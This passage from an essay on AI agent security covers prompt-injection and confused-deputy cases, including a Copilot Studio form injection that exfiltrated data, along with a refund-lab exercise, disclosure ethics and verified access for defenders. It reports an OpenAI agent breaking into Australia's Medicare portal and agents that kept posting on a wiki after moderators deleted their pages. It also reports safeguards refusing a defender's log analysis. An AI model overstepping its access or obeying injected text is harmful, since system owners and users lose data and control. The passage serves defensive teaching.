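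According to CSO Online (2026), the company Capsule Security found that text in a form on SharePoint, Microsoft's system for sharing documents and lists within organisations, could override an agent's intended task and make it send data to an attacker's server. The agent treated what a stranger had typed into the form as instructions.

Sources label the flaw differently. Microsoft's record uses CWE-77 (command injection). The VentureBeat article *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* uses OWASP's ASI01 (goal hijacking) and also calls the flaw a confused deputy.

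Microsoft's choice of CWE-77 is defensible, since it is the parent of CWE-1427, but it isn't very informative. MITRE had published the more specific CWE-1427 more than a year before Microsoft released its record. The full title of CWE-77 refers to "special elements used in a command", such as a punctuation mark that ends one database instruction and starts another. A prompt injection can be written in ordinary English without any special elements, but a defender who read only the official record might look for dangerous characters to remove from the form.

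The incident resembles the ticket version in structure. A stranger supplies text, and an agent with access to private data reads it and acts. Whether Siu and colleagues' condition applies depends on who started the task. An employee who asked the agent to process the form may have had every right to the data. But if the form started the agent automatically, there may have been no logged-in user whose rights could be checked.

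Claw Times, a news aggregator, reports that Capsule told Microsoft about the flaw on 24 November 2025 and that Microsoft patched it on 15 January 2026. The aggregator also claims that the patch didn't fully prevent data from leaving. Microsoft's record lists an official fix, and nothing in it confirms that claim. If the claim is right, the patch may have made the injection harder but left the agent able to send private data to strangers.

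Salesforce, whose Agentforce product had a similar flaw, told VentureBeat that it had repaired "the specific scenario described". According to Claw Times, Salesforce also made human confirmation the default for agents' email actions. Confirmation is the more useful measure because it can stop a differently worded attack, as long as the person reads what they are approving.

### A procedure for classifying an incident

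The blue team can avoid most arguments about labels by recording the entry point, the impact and the root cause separately, and adding catalogue numbers last.

1. *Record the entry point.* Write down whose words led to the action and how they reached the model. They may have come from the user, a ticket, the agent's memory or another agent. The test with the clean ticket provides the evidence.
2. *Record the impact.* Write down what the agent did, which credential it used and what harm resulted. Use the payment service's records, not the agent's account.
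3. *Check the user's rights.* Was the person who started the task entitled to order this action? If not, the software needs a check on that person's rights.
4. *Check the task.* Did the task require the action? If not, the agent had more authority than it needed.
5. *Check the details.* Did someone entitled to choose the amount, recipient and other details choose them? If not, the software needs limits on those values or a person's approval.
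6. *Add the labels.* CWE-1427 and AML.T0051 may describe the entry point, and CWE-862 or CWE-441 the root cause.

The team should answer questions 3 to 5 even after finding one "no". The lab's software executes any refund call, so it is vulnerable to the direct version of the attack as well as the ticket version. If every answer is "yes", the incident probably isn't a confused deputy attack. The staff member may have made a mistake, or the shop's refund policy may be too generous.

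Applied to the cases above, the procedure gives these results:

| Case | Entry point | Root cause | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund lab, direct version | The customer's own message | No check on the customer's rights | A false refund |
| Refund lab, ticket version | Text in a ticket that staff asked to have summarised | The agent could issue refunds during a summary | A false refund |
| Meta's support tool | A stranger's request | No check that the address belonged to the account | Stolen accounts |
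| Copilot Studio | Text in a form | Probably an agent that could send out private data while reading strangers' text | Exposed information |

The two versions of the refund lab have the same impact but different root causes, so they need different repairs. A record that lists only "false refund" would omit that difference. The entry for Copilot Studio is tentative because the public record describes the impact much better than the cause.

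### What a retest must include

After the repair, the blue team runs the original ticket again. A good retest also includes searching for other ways to exploit the agent and checking that it can still do its job.

| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The original ticket, with a request for a summary | A correct summary and no refund |
| Reworded tickets that the blue team hasn't seen | The same |
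| The saved refund call, replayed during a summary | The software refuses it |
| A customer asks the agent directly for a refund | The software refuses it |
| The planted text arrives by another route, such as stored memory | No refund |
| A staff member orders a £20 refund on order 7 | One refund of £20 on order 7 |
| The same order, with a call for £51, a negative amount or NaN | The software refuses it |
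| The policy file is missing or damaged | The software refuses every refund |

The team shouldn't skip the summary in the first test, because planted text can still make the model write that the shop owes the customer £20 even after the software blocks the refund. A staff member who trusts the summary may then press "Refund" herself, and every check will pass because she is entitled to order the refund and has chosen the details. Authorization checks can't fix a misleading summary, but the shop can reduce the risk by showing her the order's delivery record beside it, so that she doesn't have to rely only on the customer's words.

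The exercise lead should let the red team see why the software refused each attempt, as Mellafe Zuvic did with his attacking model. A real customer may see less, but a repair that works only while its rules are secret will stop working when someone leaks them. The team should also briefly remove the repair and confirm that the false refund returns.

MITRE recommends running each test that involves the model several times, and testing again whenever a developer changes the model or updates its weights. The shop should also retest when it adds a tool, edits a task's policy or connects a new source of text, since any of these can make unchanged code dangerous, as the new licence did at Tymshare.

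## Ethical questions that permission does not settle

A shop can permit an attack on its own agent, but other people may bear some of the risk. A student who learns the attack could use it on a different shop. Employees who don't know about a test haven't agreed to it. An AI assistant can't see who signed the rules of engagement. Other shops may run agents with the same weakness, and nobody has asked them whether the exploit should become public.

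### Teaching working attacks

A teacher could defend a course like the refund lab as follows:

1. People who have carried out an attack are better at recognising and repairing one.
2. Attackers can learn elsewhere, so leaving attacks out of a course mainly disadvantages defenders.
3. A course can teach judgement along with technique, which people who learn alone may never get.
4. Therefore, a course may teach working attacks if it also teaches when not to use them.

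Radziwill, Romano and colleagues (2015), in *The Ethics of Hacking*, rely mostly on the second and third premises. They argue that hackers will exist whatever universities do, and that the self-taught ones will probably pay less attention to ethics. The third premise depends on what the course teaches, though. A teacher writing in Times Higher Education complains that the "ethical hacking" syllabus contains no ethics, only a legal warning that mainly protects the university.

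The best argument against such courses is that they make attacks easier to learn. A determined attacker doesn't need a course, but a bored student might never have bothered to learn alone. If even a few students misuse what they learn, the victims are strangers who got nothing from the course. Radziwill and colleagues cite interviews with six criminal hackers who started out only curious. They were rarely caught, and came to believe that helping themselves was fine as long as nobody got hurt. This is worrying, but it supports punishing early offences more than it supports keeping attacks out of the classroom.

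Another objection, which Radziwill and colleagues draw from Courtney Falk's work, is that nobody should teach break-in techniques because breaking in without permission is wrong even with good intentions. But testers use the same techniques with permission. Breaking in uninvited is wrong because there is no consent, and a course can teach students this along with the techniques.

Evidence about what students actually do is limited. Hynninen, in *Student Perceptions of Ethics in Cybersecurity Education*, considers the claim that such courses produce criminals to be mostly anecdotal. He analysed 110 reflections from students on a course that included making a phishing site and ransomware. Defensive skills appeared in 82 reflections and offensive skills in 54. However, the students were writing for their own teacher and for credit, so anyone planning a crime would be unlikely to have mentioned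 it.

*Ethical Hacking in Information Security Curricula* (2016) uses surveys and logs of students' malicious activity, and finds a potentially high risk of inappropriate and illegal behaviour. The evidence is therefore more than anecdotal, although it is hard to know how the same students would have behaved without the course. The article still recommends teaching both attack and defence, with safeguards. In *Is Teaching Hacking in Academia Ethical?*, Gröbert, Kornau and Pimenidis also conclude that the benefits justify the risks, but they were judging a kind of course they taught themselves.

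The Menlo Report, ethical guidance for computing research that the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012, helps more with designing a course than with deciding whether to offer one. Its four principles are respect for persons, beneficence, justice, and respect for law and the public interest. Justice is the difficult one here because students get most of the benefit while strangers bear much of the risk. A teacher can reduce that risk by using an invented agent and grading students' explanations and repairs rather than the number of successful attacks.

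*Pedagogic Challenges in Teaching Cyber Security* (2022) lists the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, among those relevant to security courses. The ACM code generally limits members to authorised access, except when the public good compels otherwise. A well-meaning student could easily misread that exception as allowing an uninvited test of a real shop, so the teacher should discuss it before handing out the ticket.

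AI has strengthened the second premise. In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) point out that people with no training can now get a model to write an exploit, so they miss the ethical education that used to come with that training. Withholding the technique from a supervised class therefore protects strangers less than it once did. On balance, a course should teach the refund exploit. Happe and colleagues find codes of conduct, supervision and certification among the safeguards in earlier work, and a small lab can easily manage the first two.

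### Deceiving the defenders

A short deception may be justified if customers depend on the shop's staff to notice an attack and only an unannounced test can show whether they would. A real attacker would deceive the same employees without limits.

The shop may agree to a test that its employees haven't agreed to. If a support worker overlooks a false refund during the test, her manager may blame her for it, even though she couldn't have refused to take part. She may also have less to gain from the result than the shop does. After repeated tests, staff could dismiss a real attack as another drill.

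Under the Menlo Report, respect for persons normally calls for informed consent. Staff can't consent in advance to the details of a surprise test, but they can agree to rules for such tests. The shop could tell them that it runs a few unannounced tests a year, never fakes redundancies or family emergencies, and doesn't discipline anyone over the results. Staff could then object to the rules without learning the test dates. Knowing about the tests may make them slightly more alert than usual, but that seems an acceptable drawback.

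One of the studies Hynninen reviews shows why the deceived party's view matters. Teachers challenged students to break into offices and steal staff members' laptops. The students became more aware of security mechanisms and didn't consider the exercise harmful, though they didn't find it especially useful. Their opinion can't settle whether it was harmless, because the laptops belonged to the staff.

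Afterwards, the exercise lead owes the defenders a prompt, full explanation. They need to know which events were real, because someone who spent a night worrying about customers' data may still be worrying. They should also be paid for any extra hours and get a chance to correct the account of what they did. Reports should describe what the team missed without naming individuals.

The joint exercise that European financial regulators require may come up to ten weeks after the attack ends. Someone who thinks she let a thief in should not have to wait that long, so she should get a short personal explanation first. The police and customers never agreed to the rules of the test, so the exercise lead should stop it before the deception reaches them. If the defenders have already called the police or warned customers, the lead has to tell them too that it was a test.

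The refund lab has no need to deceive students, because they receive the whole exploit. In a version with false alarms, students only need advance warning that some reports may be false.

### When an AI assistant can't check permission

A member of the blue team might ask an AI assistant to help reproduce the false refund and say that the exercise lead has approved it. The assistant can't check this. Helping everyone who makes the claim would help some attackers, but refusing everyone would fail defenders who are telling the truth, while attackers could use tools that don't require a justification.

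Hugging Face ran into the second problem in July 2026, when it analysed a break-in to its own systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes running AI agents over more than 17,000 recorded events to work out what the attacker had done. Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) from the Chinese company Z.ai. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and no stolen credentials left Hugging Face's machines. Fortune (2026) later reported that the models that had refused much of the work were Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

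The case shows that safeguards obstructed a real defender, but it can't show how many attackers the same safeguards stopped. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, therefore went too far when he concluded that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle, as Fortune (2026) reported. Hugging Face itself wrote that the case was not an argument against safety measures. It advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident, which is sensible for a company with suitable hardware but difficult for a small one.

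The choice can be put roughly in numbers. Let q be the share of people sending a given request who are attackers, B the benefit of helping an honest one, and H the harm of helping an attacker. Helping everyone does more good than harm if

(1 − q)B > qH.

If one requester in 100 is an attacker, helping is worthwhile unless the harm from helping an attacker is more than 99 times the benefit of helping a legitimate requester. Both should include only the difference the assistant makes, so both are small if a free model would do the job equally well. Nobody knows the share of attackers precisely, but this comparison shows why log analysis and exploit writing deserve different answers. Explaining an attack that has already happened gives an attacker little help, so the harm is low even if the share of attackers isn't.

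#### What the details of a request are worth

| Detail | Why it matters if true | How easily someone could fake it |
|---|---|---|
| "I have permission" | The owner has agreed | One sentence is enough |
| A sandbox | The attack can't reach outsiders | Easy to claim, but hard to fake if the provider runs the sandbox |
| Supplied code | The exploit may work only on that code | Anyone can paste public or stolen code |
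| A repair goal | The user needs a test and a fix | Easy to claim, and an attacker can throw the fix away |
| A mock key and invented orders | Success takes nothing of value | Easy to replace with real details later |
| A verified account | The provider knows who is asking | Harder, though people can steal or lend accounts |

Since most of these are easy to fake, the assistant should consider how useful its answer would be to someone who had made them all up. Supplied code still helps by this standard, because an exploit tailored to software that exists only in one lab is useless elsewhere, even to someone who lied to get it.

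The refund ticket is different because its wording might work on other agents. But the blue team already has the ticket and needs help with rebuilding the agent, running the clean version, replaying the saved call, calculating the intervals and writing the repair. An assistant can do all of that without producing new attack text, so it doesn't have to decide whether to believe the claim of permission. The retest is harder because somebody wants a batch of newly worded tickets, and the provider then needs better evidence of permission than the conversation can supply.

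#### Verified access

Providers now collect some of that evidence in advance. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares responses to the same request for a working demonstration of a published vulnerability. GPT-5.5 refuses ordinary users and offers safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions. For a verified defender, it writes the exploit and a vulnerable server to run it on. If the user then asks to try the exploit on a live target, GPT-5.5 declines, and only GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offers to a smaller group, goes ahead. The sample request contains no evidence that the target's owner agreed, so preventing an unauthorized attack depends on how well OpenAI vetted the user.

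The same problem appears in the figures OpenAI published in August. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduces two tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defenders and Daybreak Red for advanced work. On an internal test made up of advanced attack requests, models completed these shares:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary safeguards | 1.5% |
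| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

The last figure is good news for testers, many of whom had been meeting high refusal rates, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). But a model that completes 95% of such requests does little to separate defenders from attackers. For that, OpenAI relies on identity checks, account security, monitoring, restrictions on use and legal attestations.

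Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers. Defense Access covers incident response and validating vulnerabilities, and is open to individuals with government identification. Red Team Access covers exploit development and authorised penetration tests, and only organisations can apply. An in-house red team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews applications for this tier with the US government. The refund lab's blue team could probably do its work with Defense Access, while its red team would need Red Team Access.

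This is much better evidence than a sentence in a prompt, but it has gaps. The confirmation about authorised tests is still the applicant's word. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days, which is too slow for a company that applies during a break-in. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also lists reasons unrelated to honesty for rejecting organisations, including the risk that someone could force them to hand over access. Honest defenders in some countries may therefore have to depend on open-weight models. Happe and colleagues note that these models avoid unfair gatekeeping, but that users can remove their safeguards.

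Verified access also creates a new kind of authority that attackers can misuse. Suppose an attacker who couldn't pass the checks plants text in a public code repository, and a verified tester asks her assistant to review it. The planted text might make the assistant a confused deputy, leading it to write or run an exploit that it would have refused to produce for the attacker. Checking the tester's identity doesn't prevent this, because she is who she claims to be. As with the refund agent, software has to limit each session to its task and its permitted targets.

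Lying to an assistant to get an exploit is different from a confused-deputy attack. The assistant believes something false, but being able to write code doesn't give it authority over anyone's system. It may still do harm, so requests for new attack text should require a verified account. Refusing to help unverified users with logs, controls or repairs would hinder defenders considerably and attackers very little.

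### Telling the owner and publishing the exploit

If the blue team traces its agent's flaw to a public software package, real shops that use it may have the same flaw. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the package's maintainers privately and publishes after they have had time to repair it, while under full disclosure the finder publishes immediately. Happe and colleagues describe a long-running dispute in which many practitioners wanted full disclosure to force defenders to act, while vendors and emergency response teams preferred coordination.

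One reason to delay publishing an exploit is that attackers can use it within minutes, while most users can't repair the software themselves. But criminals may already know about the flaw, and a vendor that faces no deadline can leave users exposed indefinitely. A private report to the vendor with a fixed publication date largely addresses both concerns. If attacks have already begun, users should get a warning and a temporary workaround sooner, even if the exploit stays private.

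OpenAI followed the coordinated route after GPT-5.6-Cyber found two flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Researchers confirmed the findings and reported them to Google before OpenAI described them publicly. Confirmation matters because false reports waste maintainers' time. Happe and colleagues recount that the maintainers of cURL, a widely used networking tool, stopped paying for reports after a flood of AI-written ones, when the share of valid reports had fallen from about 15% to 5%. Reports later improved so much that the maintainers were spending hours a day on good ones. Finders may therefore have to allow more time for repairs, even when every report is correct.

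#### Flaws that nobody can fully repair

Coordinated disclosure assumes that publication becomes fairly safe after some date. If David C is right about prompt injection, that date may never come for the model itself. Happe and colleagues raise a related problem with general-purpose attack agents. These agents don't target one known flaw, so there is no single vendor to notify or patch to wait for.

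The finder of an exploit like the refund ticket can treat the software flaw and the ticket's wording separately. The software's owner can add the missing authorization check, and the finder can publish the flaw once that repair is available. Publishing the wording would give defenders a realistic test, but thieves could also copy it and use it on other shops. The finder should publish how the attack works, what it requires and how to limit the damage, and share the exact text only with the model provider and vetted defenders. Staying silent until models become immune would leave other shops unaware that they need the check.

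#### The Medicare portal

Someone who finds a security flaw has a duty to report it, and also to tell the owner about the intrusion if their own software has already used the flaw to break in. OpenAI had both duties after one of its agents got into a website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, running without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then found a way to make the server for Medicare's statistics portal carry out instructions through its public interface, without a password. It read parts of internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence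 that it had accessed patient records.

The agent wasn't a confused deputy, because nobody had planted text to misdirect it. The portal's server was closer to one, since it used its own file access on behalf of an anonymous visitor.

| Date (2026, Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally |
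| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible, see the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability |
| 24 September | The government announces the breach |

OpenAI can reasonably say it didn't know about the intrusion at first. It found the incident while reviewing billions of agent runs, and it may have wanted to be sure of the facts before alarming a government. That could excuse much of the first 54 days, but not easily the 29 days between the latest possible date of the internal record and the email. Telling a system's owner privately doesn't help attackers, so the usual reason for delaying publication doesn't apply. Uncertainty about what happened was a reason to write sooner, because the agency had server records that OpenAI lacked. Until the agency knew, it couldn't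 preserve those records, fix the vulnerability or check whether anyone else had used it. Anthropic, by comparison, began contacting the organisations its models had broken into within days of identifying them.

The company also reported the breach through the wrong channel. An inbox for public tips is fine for a stranger who has noticed a flaw, but a company whose own agent has been inside a government server should telephone someone. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was deeply disappointed by the delay, and that investigators would also examine why the government hadn't detected the breach. The government was slow too. Its staff took about a day and a half to notice the email, and the prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

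An owner is entitled to judge the seriousness of an intrusion for itself, even when the impact is fairly small, as it was here. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor" and that OpenAI described the data as aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI could not have been certain from its own records alone that the impact was small.

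In an earlier case, OpenAI may have told nobody. Fortune (2026) describes agents that filled a German wiki with messages to one another, and kept doing so after moderators began deleting the pages in June. The activity stopped abruptly after people or organisations linked to OpenAI visited the wiki. Researchers inferred from this timing that the company had found out and shut the agents down, apparently without disclosing it, but the timing does not prove this. If the researchers are right, OpenAI owed the moderators an explanation, even though no secret data was at stake, because they had spent their own time cleaning up the wiki.

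An exercise lead can prevent this kind of delay by deciding before the first run whom to notify and by when. For each outside service the agent could reach if the firewall failed, the rules of engagement should name a person to call and a deadline, such as 24 hours after anyone suspects an intrusion. The first call can be short and incomplete, as long as it includes the time, the affected system and the name of someone who can answer questions.
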